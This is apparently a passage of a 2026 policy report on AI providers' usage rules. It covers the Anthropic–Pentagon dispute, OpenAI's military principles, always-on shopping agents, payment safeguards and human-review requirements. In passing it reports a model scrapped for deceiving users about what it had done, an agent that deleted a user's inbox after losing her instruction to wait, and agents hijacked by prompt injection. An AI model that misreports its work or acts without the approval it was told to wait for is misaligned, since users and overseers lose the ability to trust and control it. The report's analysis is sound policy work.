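The Pentagon's best argument is that a company that forbids a lawful military use replaces a public decision with a private one. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of military conduct, and officers answer for breaking them, but nobody elected Amodei. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, made the related practical point that a military faces uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

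As an example of this uncertainty, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A ship's crew under attack by dozens of drones can't wait for the company to answer a call. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines."

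Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given what a mistake could do. He presented this as knowledge about how the model fails, and said he wasn't second-guessing the military's expertise. The company that trains a model knows things about it that a general doesn't. Even as a coding agent, Claude has sometimes deleted shared work by mistake, though developers can often restore deleted files. Errors in civilian work don't show how often Claude would misidentify a target, but a mistaken missile strike would be irreversible.

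Anthropic justified the surveillance restriction differently. It argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law never anticipated, so requiring uses to be lawful offered too little protection. The two sides disagree most directly on this point, because the Pentagon wants the law to be the limit. Better models would weaken Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons but would probably make its concern about surveillance more serious.

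Anthropic may be right that Claude isn't ready for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon may be right not to rely on a supplier that can veto military uses. The natural result would be to stop doing business with each other, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another provider. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point to the appeals court. The Pentagon's argument about authority is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a much weaker reason to tell every military contractor to cut ties with Anthropic.

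### What OpenAI agreed to

On February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the Pentagon. He said it reflected OpenAI's prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and its principle of "human responsibility for the use of force." The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI offered no proof that the contract did what the company claimed. Amodei reportedly called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published.

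OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on July 8, lists three restrictions in the contract. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions. As written, these restrictions cover both uses Anthropic had refused to allow and add a third.

The Pentagon may have accepted these terms because of how they define human control. On the same day, OpenAI published its National Security Principles, which apply to the Pentagon contract and rule out uses of force without "appropriate human judgment and accountability." Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, attributing "appropriate human judgment" to the Pentagon.

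Under the principles, this "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action." People must instead make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target and where and how long the system may operate.

Suppose a commander authorizes a group of drones to attack radar trucks within a ten-kilometer square for the next six hours. The drones identify 20 vehicles as radar trucks and destroy them all, but one is actually a water truck. The commander chose the kind of target, the area and the time limit, so the operation might satisfy the principles even though nobody looked at the water truck before the attack. OpenAI says it would give a system like this "heightened scrutiny," but doesn't ban it outright. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare presumably would cover it.

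This resembles OpenAI's old production review more than a human in the loop, because a person approves the system and its limits in advance. However, the same document prohibits a system from deciding on its own that someone meets the legal standard for arrest.

The contract's restriction on directing autonomous weapons sounds stricter than the principles, although OpenAI describes the two as consistent. If they are consistent, "autonomous weapons" may mean only weapons that lack the required human judgment, which might exclude the drones in the example.

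OpenAI also told Amnesty International that its policies have long prohibited automating high-stakes national security decisions "without appropriate human review." Review normally means that a person examines a particular decision, whereas judgment about the conditions of deployment is broader and much easier to exercise over a system that makes hundreds of decisions an hour.

In its principles, OpenAI acknowledges that human reviewers may defer to a system, lack the time to assess its output, or be unable to step in. It says it will consider whether a person can exercise real judgment, not just whether one is "nominally in the loop." Most people in Anthropic's test of permission prompts approved a dangerous command, which shows how easily review can fail. An officer who approves 20 targets in two minutes may provide little more protection than one who carefully set the boundaries that morning.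 This is the best defense of OpenAI's approach, but it holds only if the boundaries are narrow, and the principles set no maximum area, time or number of targets.

### Who can check

Providers can often see the requests that ordinary customers send, but military customers are harder to monitor. The California court found that Anthropic can't view the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its usage policy by technical means. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. Anthropic's two restrictions relied on the Pentagon's promise to follow them, and Anthropic had little way of knowing whether the Pentagon kept that promise.

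OpenAI may have somewhat more control. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Announces 3 Key Principles Guiding AI Deployment* reports that OpenAI kept "full discretion over its safety stack," meaning the technical safeguards around its models. If that is accurate, OpenAI can build a model that refuses some requests whatever the contract says. This is a little strange, because the Pentagon cited Anthropic's ability to shape Claude's behavior as one reason for calling the company a risk.

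But a safeguard that detects a request to pick a target can't detect whether an officer will examine the answer. OpenAI mostly relies on the government for that check. It says in its principles that it is "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI" and that its view of sensitive work may be limited. It wants officials with suitable authority and expertise to oversee risky uses, with audit logs or monitoring software where the risk justifies them. In a separate statement on democratic oversight, OpenAI concedes that traditional methods become "nearly impossible" when small teams have to review systems operating at machine speed.

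OpenAI also plans to interpret the principles case by case, building up precedents. It promises to share those precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations, but does not promise to make them public, so outsiders may never learn what it has accepted as "appropriate."

A provider that suspects a violation can still ask questions, but Anthropic's experience suggests that doing so is risky. News outlets reported that the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software contractor, about Claude's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael nevertheless counted the questions against Anthropic in his memo recommending the designation.

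OpenAI would face the same problem if it wanted to enforce its own restrictions. Henderson warned in her dissent that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat."

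## 2026: Personal agents that send email and buy things

Unlike the Pentagon, which negotiated its own usage policies, consumers accept standard terms. In the autumn of 2026, those terms began to cover agents that work while the user is doing something else. Meta released Muse on September 8, and OpenAI released Dots three weeks later. The earlier Operator and ChatGPT agent started when a user typed a request and stopped once they finished it, but Muse and Dots keep running, each on its own computer, and can suggest or begin work that nobody requested that day.

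### What Muse and Dots do

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* described the product as "always-on agents built to handle everything." In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a user bought a television a few weeks ago, and the store has since cut the price by $300. Her dot notices the sale, looks up the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once she approves. A dot can also notice an unexpected increase in an internet bill and look for a better deal.

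Muse, Meta's personal agent, does similar work. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* lists its tasks as reading email, booking travel, filling in forms, negotiating and paying. One of Meta's sample messages is "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" In *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent*, Kantra (2026) writes that Meta wants all this to happen "without your constant supervision."

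Both agents need a lot of access. Muse can connect to apps for email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and smart-home devices, according to ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*. Users choose the apps and can withdraw permission later. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* reports that Muse also uses Instagram and Facebook to learn about the user. A dot can browse, send email or make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that a dot can now sign in to websites through a password manager, so the user no longer has to take over and type a password, as with Operator.

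Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried a dot before the launch and was impressed. It turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy, and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped complete an insurance form by finding his lease and checking city websites, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of his account. These tasks were ordinary, but several involved other people, who would have had to deal with any mistakes the dot made.

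Muse launched in the United States with a free tier. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but OpenAI offers Dots only to those on paid plans. Dots were first available to subscribers paying at least $100 a month. Starting November 18, OpenAI turned them on by default for eligible business customers on its Enterprise plan, unless an administrator opted out. On December 2, it extended them to the $20 plan and to Europe.

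This looks like Anthropic's gradual release of its browser agent, but Anthropic was waiting for better security results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that Dots needed a lot of computing power, and that a limited release would also help OpenAI learn how people used them. The main change by December was lower cost. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI now sends many tasks to cheaper models, one of which costs about a seventh as much as the original on harder everyday tasks. OpenAI also said it had worked with early users to make Dots more reliable, but it attributed the wider release to efficiency.

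### What the agents ask first

Meta itself chose the main points at which its AI agent, Muse, needs the user's approval. Muse asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase, but can do "low-risk" tasks without asking, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*. Somebody still has to decide which tasks are low-risk, and the type of app isn't much of a guide, since turning on a lamp and unlocking the front door are both smart-home commands. Meta also monitors Muse's actions and can intervene when its security system detects something sensitive.

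OpenAI leaves more of the decision to the user. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set preferences for what a dot may do on its own. It also describes a separate check before the dot acts, which sounds much like the second model that reviews a coding agent's riskier commands. Users can pause a dot at any time.

The custom rules improve on the "always allow" button that OpenAI put in custom GPTs. A user could presumably let her dot answer the volunteers at her charity event but not her boss. But she has to foresee which cases need a rule, and few people would think to write one about turning down radio interviews until a dot had turned one down.

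Reviewing the agent's work also depends on the agent reporting it honestly. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI's executives stressed that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which they considered much better aligned. Within two months, OpenAI had moved some of the work to other models to save money. There is no particular reason to think those models lie more, but the executives' assurance about GPT-6 Astra doesn't apply to them.

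Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that dots will soon have their own email addresses, and that a user will be able to copy a dot in on a conversation. This would partly solve a problem with ChatGPT agent, whose messages to a plumber appeared to come from the user. A plumber who gets an email from a dot's own address is more likely to realize that an agent wrote it. If OpenAI lets a dot read mail from anyone, the address would also give strangers another way to send it text, including prompt injections.

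### How an agent pays

Giving an agent a credit card number is the simplest way to let it shop, but also the most dangerous. The agent could use the number at any store, and an attacker who hijacked the agent could steal the number. In 2025, OpenAI required Operator's users to enter card details themselves. Newer products withhold the number from the agent and give it a substitute that is less useful if stolen.

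OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13 for US Pro subscribers and extended it to US Plus subscribers in December. Wallet gives the store a payment token, a substitute for the card number. OpenAI says agents can pay without access to the card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Meta's Muse uses a one-time virtual card from the payments company Stripe. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp US only*, Meta generates a new card for each transaction, so a thief can't use a number that a store later leaks.

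A payment company can restrict a token further. In September 2025, Stripe and OpenAI introduced tokens for an earlier way of buying things inside ChatGPT. Each token worked only at a particular store, up to a certain amount and for a limited time. If an attacker persuaded an agent to spend one at another store, the payment would fail even if the agent noticed nothing wrong. A limit in the prompt, such as "spend no more than $90," is much weaker because the model has to understand, remember and follow it.

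Even a spending limit that the payment system enforces is fairly crude. A $90 per-purchase cap stops a $900 purchase, but it doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing for $84, or from making ten $89 purchases unless there is also a cap on the total.

The parties also need a record of what the user wanted, in case they later disagree. Google proposed one in September 2025 as part of its Agent Payments Protocol, a common set of rules for stores, banks and agents. When the user is present, she approves a particular cart, and her device adds a digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone later changes the items or the price. When she won't be present, she signs her instructions in advance, for example to buy two concert tickets for up to $200 as soon as they go on sale. The bank can then compare the purchase with what she signed.

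The signature proves that she agreed to those words, but not that the agent interpreted them sensibly. The agent could follow the instructions and still buy two seats behind a pillar for $198. Signed instructions are therefore most useful for purchases that are easy to specify, such as a particular model of printer cartridge, and much less useful for choosing a gift.

OpenAI currently requires the user to be present for Wallet purchases, but Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company as expecting users to delegate more over time. A dot may also make some purchases outside Wallet. OpenAI's terms refer to "any account or payment method" the user provides, and many people have cards saved in their store accounts. The Wallet fingerprint check applies only to Wallet, so if a dot signed in to one of those accounts, the custom rules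 and the separate check would have to stop an unwanted purchase.

### One purchase, from request to refund

Suppose a customer sends her dot to the furniture shop's website and pays through Wallet.

1. On Monday, she asks the dot to find a brass reading lamp for under $90, delivered by Friday.
2. The dot compares several websites and puts a $76 lamp in the shop's cart. Delivery is another $8.
3. ChatGPT shows her the lamp and the $84 total, and she chooses a card.
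4. She approves the purchase with her fingerprint.
5. Wallet sends the shop a payment token, and her bank accepts the charge.
6. The lamp arrives on Thursday, and it is nickel. The dot selected the wrong finish, and she hadn't noticed in the picture.
7. The dot finds the shop's return policy and, once she approves, asks for a refund. The shop returns $76 but keeps the delivery charge.

The mistake cost her $8, and she had to go to the post office. If the shop hadn't accepted returns, it would have cost her $84. Who pays depends mostly on what went wrong. The table shows the likely result for a credit card purchase in the US.

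| What went wrong | What she can do | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| She ordered brass and the shop sent nickel | Ask the shop for a refund, then dispute the charge with her bank | The shop |
| The dot ordered nickel and she approved it | Use the shop's return policy | She does, for anything the shop won't refund |
| The dot chose a fake shop that never sent a lamp | Dispute the charge with her bank | The fake shop or the company that processed its payments |
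| A thief used her card without permission | Report it to her bank | The bank or the shop, since federal law limits her share to $50 |

OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for transactions made on their behalf and tell them to monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. Wallet preserves the card's usual protections for "eligible disputes," but a user who has approved the exact total with a fingerprint will probably struggle to convince the bank that the purchase was unauthorized.

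The fingerprint check is therefore good at keeping out thieves but not so good at catching an order for the wrong lamp. It also makes it harder for the user to blame anyone else for the mistake, since it produces evidence that they agreed.

Some purchases may never reach her for approval. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated in May, exclude alcohol, prescription medicine, firearms, gambling and cryptocurrency, among other things, from its commerce features. An adult who wants her dot to order wine may therefore have to buy it herself. The law restricts many of the excluded goods by age, or card networks treat them as risky, so the list probably reflects ordinary retail regulation more than doubts about the agent. The policies also bar merchants from hiding fees or posting fake reviews.

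Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. Meta also says that nothing users tell Muse reaches its advertising systems, but it would still earn money when users buy what Muse suggests. The Halloween message might help a parent who had forgotten the date, but it is also a sales pitch from a company that would get part of the price. Requiring approval lets the user refuse, though Meta will have some reason to make approval as quick as possible.

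### Automatic posting to public accounts

In 2021, OpenAI did not allow tweet generators, and AI21 Labs required a person to check posts that more than 100 people might see. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* now suggests that users have a dot turn an interview transcript into "show notes and social posts."

Posting the text online is a separate step. AI21 still had its 100-person limit in August 2024. Cohere also restricted automated posting in spring 2024, but it updated its policy that November, so the older rule may no longer apply. OpenAI relies on general bans on spam, deception and impersonation, and on its guidance against concealing AI's role. Under those rules, a person can probably let an agent post a daily weather report to her own account without reading it first, provided she isn't misleading anyone.

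A website may have stricter rules than the AI provider. The *Automation rules* of X (formerly Twitter), updated in April 2026, allow accounts to post automatically for "entertainment, informational, or novelty purposes" and don't require a person to review each post. Users may not automate likes, posts about trending topics, or nearly identical messages from several accounts.

X restricts replies much more tightly. Anyone who wants to run an AI reply bot needs X's written approval first. Automated replies can go only to people who have indicated that they want them, with an easy way to opt out and a limit of one reply per interaction. X also tells developers to get explicit consent before sending automated replies or messages.

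These rules are almost the reverse of AI21's, because X lets accounts post publicly without review but restricts what they send to individuals. AI21 was presumably worried about a mistake or a lie reaching a large audience. X has to keep bots from driving users away by replying to everything they write, and a post from an account with no followers bothers few people.

X allows a birdwatcher's agent to post each morning's sightings through an app that uses X's API, as long as the app has described what it will do and she has expressly agreed. Connecting the app to her account isn't enough. The agent may not post by clicking through X's website in a browser, because X bans "scripting the X website" and may permanently suspend accounts for it. If someone asks about a heron, the agent needs X's approval to write the answer.

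The ban on browser automation helps X stop spam, because X can limit or cut off an app that uses its API. X also charges developers for the API, so the ban protects its revenue too. The rule's wording doesn't show which reason mattered more.

### Agents that providers and websites don't control

OpenAI can put a security check in Wallet because it owns the product, but it can't put one in OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a free agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released, under another name, in November 2025. People install it on their own computers, choose a model to run it, and send it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. The user decides which accounts to connect and which actions need approval. The model's provider receives requests from OpenClaw but can't add a confirmation button to it.

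In early 2026, Anthropic restricted how its subscribers could use such agents. Its February terms limited the login for individual subscriptions to its own products, including Claude Code, and in April it stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw usage. Anthropic said it hadn't designed the subscriptions for the way people used these tools. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, while developers who use the API pay for what they use, and an agent that works all night can use far more computing power than someone typing questions.

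This was mainly a commercial restriction. Customers could still run OpenClaw with Claude, with the same access to their email and files, if they paid for the usage separately. This suggests that Anthropic did not consider the agent too dangerous to allow. There was a smaller safety argument, that a provider knows more about what is happening in its own software than in an outside program, but it applied equally to customers who paid through the API.

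OpenAI, by contrast, began letting people use their Plus and Pro subscriptions in other companies' apps in September, starting with about 15 partners, according to Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026). A month later, it tightened its rules for services that give other people direct access to its models. From November 20, these services need OpenAI's review and approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). A website that resells access to GPT-6 through a text box needs approval, much as it would have in 2021, but the furniture shop's email assistant doesn't, because it uses the model for its own features.

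Websites can also refuse to deal with agents, including ones that the provider and the user have both approved. Resy, which takes restaurant reservations, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It has good reason to, because if agents check for a free table every few seconds, people who look for one themselves won't get any. Requiring users to confirm each booking doesn't prevent this, since they want the tables and would approve.

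The best-known dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and had continued after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. The order distinguished between permission from the customer and permission from Amazon. An appeals court soon put it on hold.

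Amazon's security argument is reasonable, because an agent in a customer's account can see addresses and past orders, and an attacker may be able to hijack it. Amazon also sells advertising in its search results, which is worth less if software does the searching, and it has its own shopping agents, including Buy for Me, which makes purchases on other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. Amazon could reasonably answer that its agent identifies itself, and its allegation that Perplexity disguised its agent is the strongest part of its case. A rule that lets a store exclude a customer's agent for ignoring advertisements is much harder to justify.

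A store can't apply any rule fairly if it can't tell which visitors are agents. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that OpenAI's agent adds a cryptographic signature to every request it sends to a website, so the site can confirm where the request came from. This makes the agent easier to admit or block. OpenAI hopes sites will admit it, and when it launched Wallet, it published guidance to help businesses avoid blocking agents by accident and to help their fraud systems recognize legitimate purchases.

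An agent now needs permission from both its user and the service it acts on. OpenAI's 2024 rule required only that a custom GPT have the user's authorization. A dot that books a table on Resy with its user's approval meets that standard, but she could still lose her account if Resy doesn't allow agents to make bookings.

### Published safeguards and a deleted inbox

The 2025 AI Agent Index assessed what safety information was available for 30 agents, using public sources and inquiries to the companies. It found no published results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents it classified as having the highest levels of autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's computer-use model.

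These counts measure disclosure, not safety, because a company may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing. They also describe the market at the end of 2025, before Muse and Dots. Still, customers can't compare tests they haven't seen. The four exceptions are all from large providers, so there is the least public evidence about agents from smaller companies, which people may also know least about.

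According to the index's entry for ChatGPT agent, users can stop the agent at any time and see a record of what it did. The agent needs their input for certain steps, such as checking out a shopping cart. But if it asks a question and the user doesn't answer, it can go ahead in some cases. This is convenient for minor choices, though it means the company has sometimes let the agent act without the user's explicit approval.

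Meta acknowledged that Muse "can and will still make mistakes," but expected its safety systems to make them much less frequent and less damaging. This expectation is plausible, but it isn't a measurement like the 92% confirmation rate OpenAI published for Operator.

The best-known accident with a personal agent happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026, she connected OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest what to remove and wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to summarize the earlier conversation to make room, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. Yue wrote on X that the agent deleted emails, while Axios says it deleted files from her Mac. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

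Yue had asked to approve each action and was also watching the agent. Her request failed as a safeguard because it was only a sentence in the conversation, which the software could lose. A separate program that held every deletion until she clicked a button would have kept working even after her instruction was lost. Watching failed because the agent was faster than she was, so a stop button is much more useful on the device the user is holding.

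One accident isn't enough to tell how often such accidents happen, and this one became famous partly because of Yue's job. People have less reason to post about an agent that sent a slightly rude email, and they may never find out about some mistakes, so the number of documented accidents is probably a poor estimate of the real total.

### Who answers for what the agent does

The Dots section of OpenAI's service terms makes users responsible for the actions their agents take and the content they share. Users must also give clear instructions, set appropriate limits, and review "actions and communications." Meta has a financial interest in purchases and OpenAI has one in subscriptions, but the user still makes the request. There is a decent argument for starting with the user when assigning responsibility, because she decides whether to connect her bank account and only she knows exactly what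 she wanted to buy.

If providers paid for every mistaken purchase, some users would approve orders carelessly or falsely claim that the agent had misunderstood their instructions. Providers would probably respond by asking for more confirmations, which people already find annoying, or by charging everyone more.

The main objection is that the user can't do much of what the terms require. OpenAI sells a dot as an assistant that finds ways to help before the user asks, but the terms make her responsible for reviewing what it does. If it sends 40 messages while she is at work, she can read them all in the evening and lose most of the time she saved, or skip them and accept the risk. An evening review is also too late to stop any of the messages from going out.

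OpenAI also controls much more of the system than the user does. It trains the model, decides which model handles a task, and designs the check that runs before the dot acts. A user can write a custom rule, but she can't find out how reliably the dot will follow it. OpenAI can test that on thousands of tasks and fix the problems it finds. A company has less reason to do this work if it never has to pay for the errors, though it could still lose customers over them.

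OpenAI's terms at least make someone accountable, as Shavit and colleagues wanted. But if a plumber drives across town because of a mistaken email from a dot, the terms don't prevent him from making a claim against OpenAI, because he never agreed to them. It's unclear whether he would succeed, and few people would sue over an afternoon's work. In Europe, where OpenAI has just introduced Dots, courts can also refuse to enforce terms that are unfair to consumers.

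A rough calculation suggests that a provider could afford to cover some mistaken purchases. Suppose a dot makes 50 purchases a year at an average of $40 and gets 5% of them wrong, which was the rate of serious mistakes in OpenAI's early trial of Operator without safeguards. That comes to $100 in wrong purchases. If returns recover half of it, the loss is $50 a year, compared with $240 for a Plus subscription. Confirmations and better models should lower the real figure, while false claims would raise it.

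Most households can manage the money lost to an agent's mistaken purchases. A provider could refund purchases in which the agent clearly ignored an instruction, such as a stated price limit, since both the provider and the user could check the order against the instruction. It could leave disputes over taste to the user and the shop. Mistakes that don't involve a purchase, such as declining an interview or deleting an inbox, are harder to resolve because card disputes and refunds are of little use.

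## 2024 to November 2026: Where policies still require a human decision

While providers were removing approval steps from coding and shopping, they still required human review where a model's output could cause someone to lose or be denied a home, a job, a loan or medical care. For example, a landlord may not let an agent evict a tenant without a person reviewing the decision. Providers call these high-risk or high-stakes uses in their policies. The wording of those policies has changed several times since 2023, and not always toward stricter review.

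### OpenAI: from banned subjects to reviewed actions

OpenAI's February 2023 policy allowed tailored legal or financial advice if a qualified person had reviewed it. As written, the policy banned telling people whether they had a health condition or how to treat one, even if a doctor had checked the answer. It also banned "high risk government decision-making" outright.

By October 2025, OpenAI had replaced these bans with conditions. Tailored advice that requires a license, including medical advice, needed "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional." Customers also needed human review to automate high-stakes decisions in 13 areas, from education and housing to migration. Although its list was longer, the newer policy let a clinic or a benefits office use the model for work that the 2023 policy had ruled out, as long as a person was involved.

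OpenAI's rule on high-stakes decisions predates the October 29, 2025, revision of its policy, the version most people cite, but it isn't clear exactly when the rule appeared. A printout of the policy from October 3 already contains it, and OpenAI's guidance for ChatGPT agent had included a similar rule since July. OpenAI's changelog describes the October 29 revision only as creating one set of policies for all its products.

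The OpenAI text that took effect on November 20, 2026, covers high-stakes "actions," by which OpenAI means any step, including a decision, transaction or submission, that significantly affects someone's safety, legal rights, ability to get essential services or similarly important interests. The text now introduces its list of areas with "such as," so a use can count as high-stakes even if its subject isn't listed.

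The new wording fits agents better, because the insurer normally makes the "decision" about an insurance claim, while the customer's own agent might send a "submission". Suppose a customer's dot fills in her claim form after a burst pipe and gives the wrong date for the damage, which could lead the insurer to refuse to pay. Under the 2026 wording, she should review the form before the dot submits it, even though the dot is working for her and isn't judging anybody. A strict reader could have found the same duty in the older text, but with some effort.

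OpenAI doesn't define "human review" in its policy or state what the reviewer has to know, how long the review should take, or whether the reviewer must be able to change the result. A customer who glances at a form before sending it might comply, and so might a recruiter who clicks through 300 rejections in one morning.

OpenAI narrowed its rule on licensed advice in the same revision. The 2025 text prohibited the "provision" of such advice without a professional, which left some doubt about whether a person could ask ChatGPT about her own lease. The 2026 text applies to "building or offering AI tools that provide others with" such advice. She can therefore ask about her lease, but a company that sells a lease-advice app must involve a lawyer. The company also must not imply that the AI holds a professional license.

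### Anthropic: from professional advice to decisions about individuals

Anthropic introduced its review requirement on June 6, 2024, for seven areas, including law, healthcare, insurance and employment. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) justified the rule on the grounds that some decisions "have significant consequences for individuals and require specialized expertise." The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page. The table compares the main requirements in the three texts.

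| | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A qualified professional in the field | A qualified professional in the field | A qualified person, with a license if the law requires one |
| What they review | Advice to the public and decisions about an individual | Advice and decisions directly affecting individuals or consumers | Recommendations about individuals in 11 areas |
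| Who must know that AI was involved | Customers or end users | People who see the model's output directly | Anyone who receives the advice or is the subject of the decision |
| Automatically published media content | High-risk | High-risk | No longer listed |
| Machines that act without approval | No specific rule | No specific rule | A person who can stop them, plus independent safety limits |

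When Anthropic announced the 2025 version, it said the requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. This exemption was smaller than it sounds, because the 2024 text had already limited mandatory review to advice for the public and decisions about an individual. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, described OpenAI's October 2025 rule on professional advice as mirroring Anthropic's revision. That overstates the similarity, since OpenAI was allowing more medical uses with a professional involved, while Anthropic was explaining where its existing rule did not apply.

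The consumer-facing test was hard to apply to hiring because when an employer asks Claude to rank applicants, the recruiter sees the ranking and the applicants don't. ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* quotes a 2025 clause that required review of decisions "directly affecting individuals," which probably covered the ranking anyway. But the employer had to disclose its use of AI only if it presented the model's output directly to the person affected, so an applicant who received an ordinary rejection email might never have learned that a model had ranked her.

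The 2026 text fixes this by requiring the employer to tell her. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for product teams, reports Anthropic's position that the duties haven't changed. For disclosure, that is hard to reconcile with the two texts, because a decision can be about a person who never sees the model's output.

Under the newer standard, reviewers no longer have to be professionals in the field. Training or experience is enough unless the law requires a license. But the standard is stricter about the review itself, which must be meaningful and done by someone with the authority to change the recommendation. An employee who can only confirm the recommendation doesn't qualify, regardless of experience.

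Anthropic has also become much more specific about which uses require human review. In employment, for example, the rule covers setting shifts and pay as well as hiring and firing. In education, it covers grading an exam that determines admission, unless the exam is multiple choice. General explanations of the law or a disease don't need review, nor does internal drafting, research or summarizing that isn't itself the final recommendation.

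The exclusion for internal work is probably the easiest part to exploit. A recruiter might ask Claude to summarize 200 applications, then read the summaries and choose ten people to interview. If a summary leaves out an applicant's best job, she could lose the interview just as she would if Claude had ranked her low. Under Anthropic's rule, the recruiter still counts as having made the decision, which is formally correct.

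Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. In *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, Rijo (2026) compared the old and new policies and found that Anthropic previously enforced its rules if it learned of a violation and may now do so if it suspects one. This could matter for human review, because Anthropic can rarely know that no person reviewed a rejection but might reasonably suspect it of a customer that issues 5,000 an hour.

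### The end of review for automatic publishing

Anthropic's 2024 list of high-risk uses included automatically generating media content and publishing it "for external consumption." OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had restricted automated posting under similar early rules. Rijo reports that Anthropic kept the item in its 2025 revision and removed it on November 12, 2026. Anthropic's high-risk rules therefore no longer require a local newspaper to have an editor read the football results Claude writes before they are published.

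The old requirement was less clear than its place on the list suggested, and a publisher could have read it as requiring an editor to review every automated article or almost none. The 2024 text required review for "advice, recommendations, or subjective decisions that directly impact individuals," which does not cover football scores. Anthropic only "strongly encouraged" review of other content.

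Anthropic now restricts deception instead. The 2026 policy bans fake reviews, networks of supposedly independent websites that hide a common source, and attempts to influence search engines or AI systems by planting content with a false origin. These rules address the worst uses of automated publishing more directly than requiring an editor's approval would, since the owner of a fake news network would approve every article. They do much less to prevent honest mistakes. If the newspaper's agent attributes a red card to the wrong player, the error isn't deliberate deception, and nobody had to read the article before it was published.

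### Google, Microsoft and the companies in between

Google's generative AI policy had appeared to prohibit all automated decisions in areas such as employment, housing and insurance. In December 2024, Google reworded it to prohibit them only if they could materially harm a person's rights and had no human supervision. A customer can therefore use Google's models to help decide who gets an apartment if a person supervises, and supervision is less demanding than reviewing each decision.

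Microsoft's equivalent rule, in the code of conduct for its enterprise AI services, requires customers to have "appropriate human oversight" of decisions that could injure someone or have a consequential effect on their legal position, finances, employment or life opportunities. Because the rule isn't limited to a fixed list of sensitive industries, it covers unusual cases well, such as a sports federation deciding whether an athlete may compete. But customers have to work out what oversight is appropriate.

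A cloud company may add its own conditions when it resells a model. Databricks' *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* requires customers to limit chat applications to particular sources or topics. OpenAI dropped its own restriction on open-ended chatbots years ago, so a developer who gets the same model through Databricks may have to implement an older style of rule.

### One insurance claim, three outcomes

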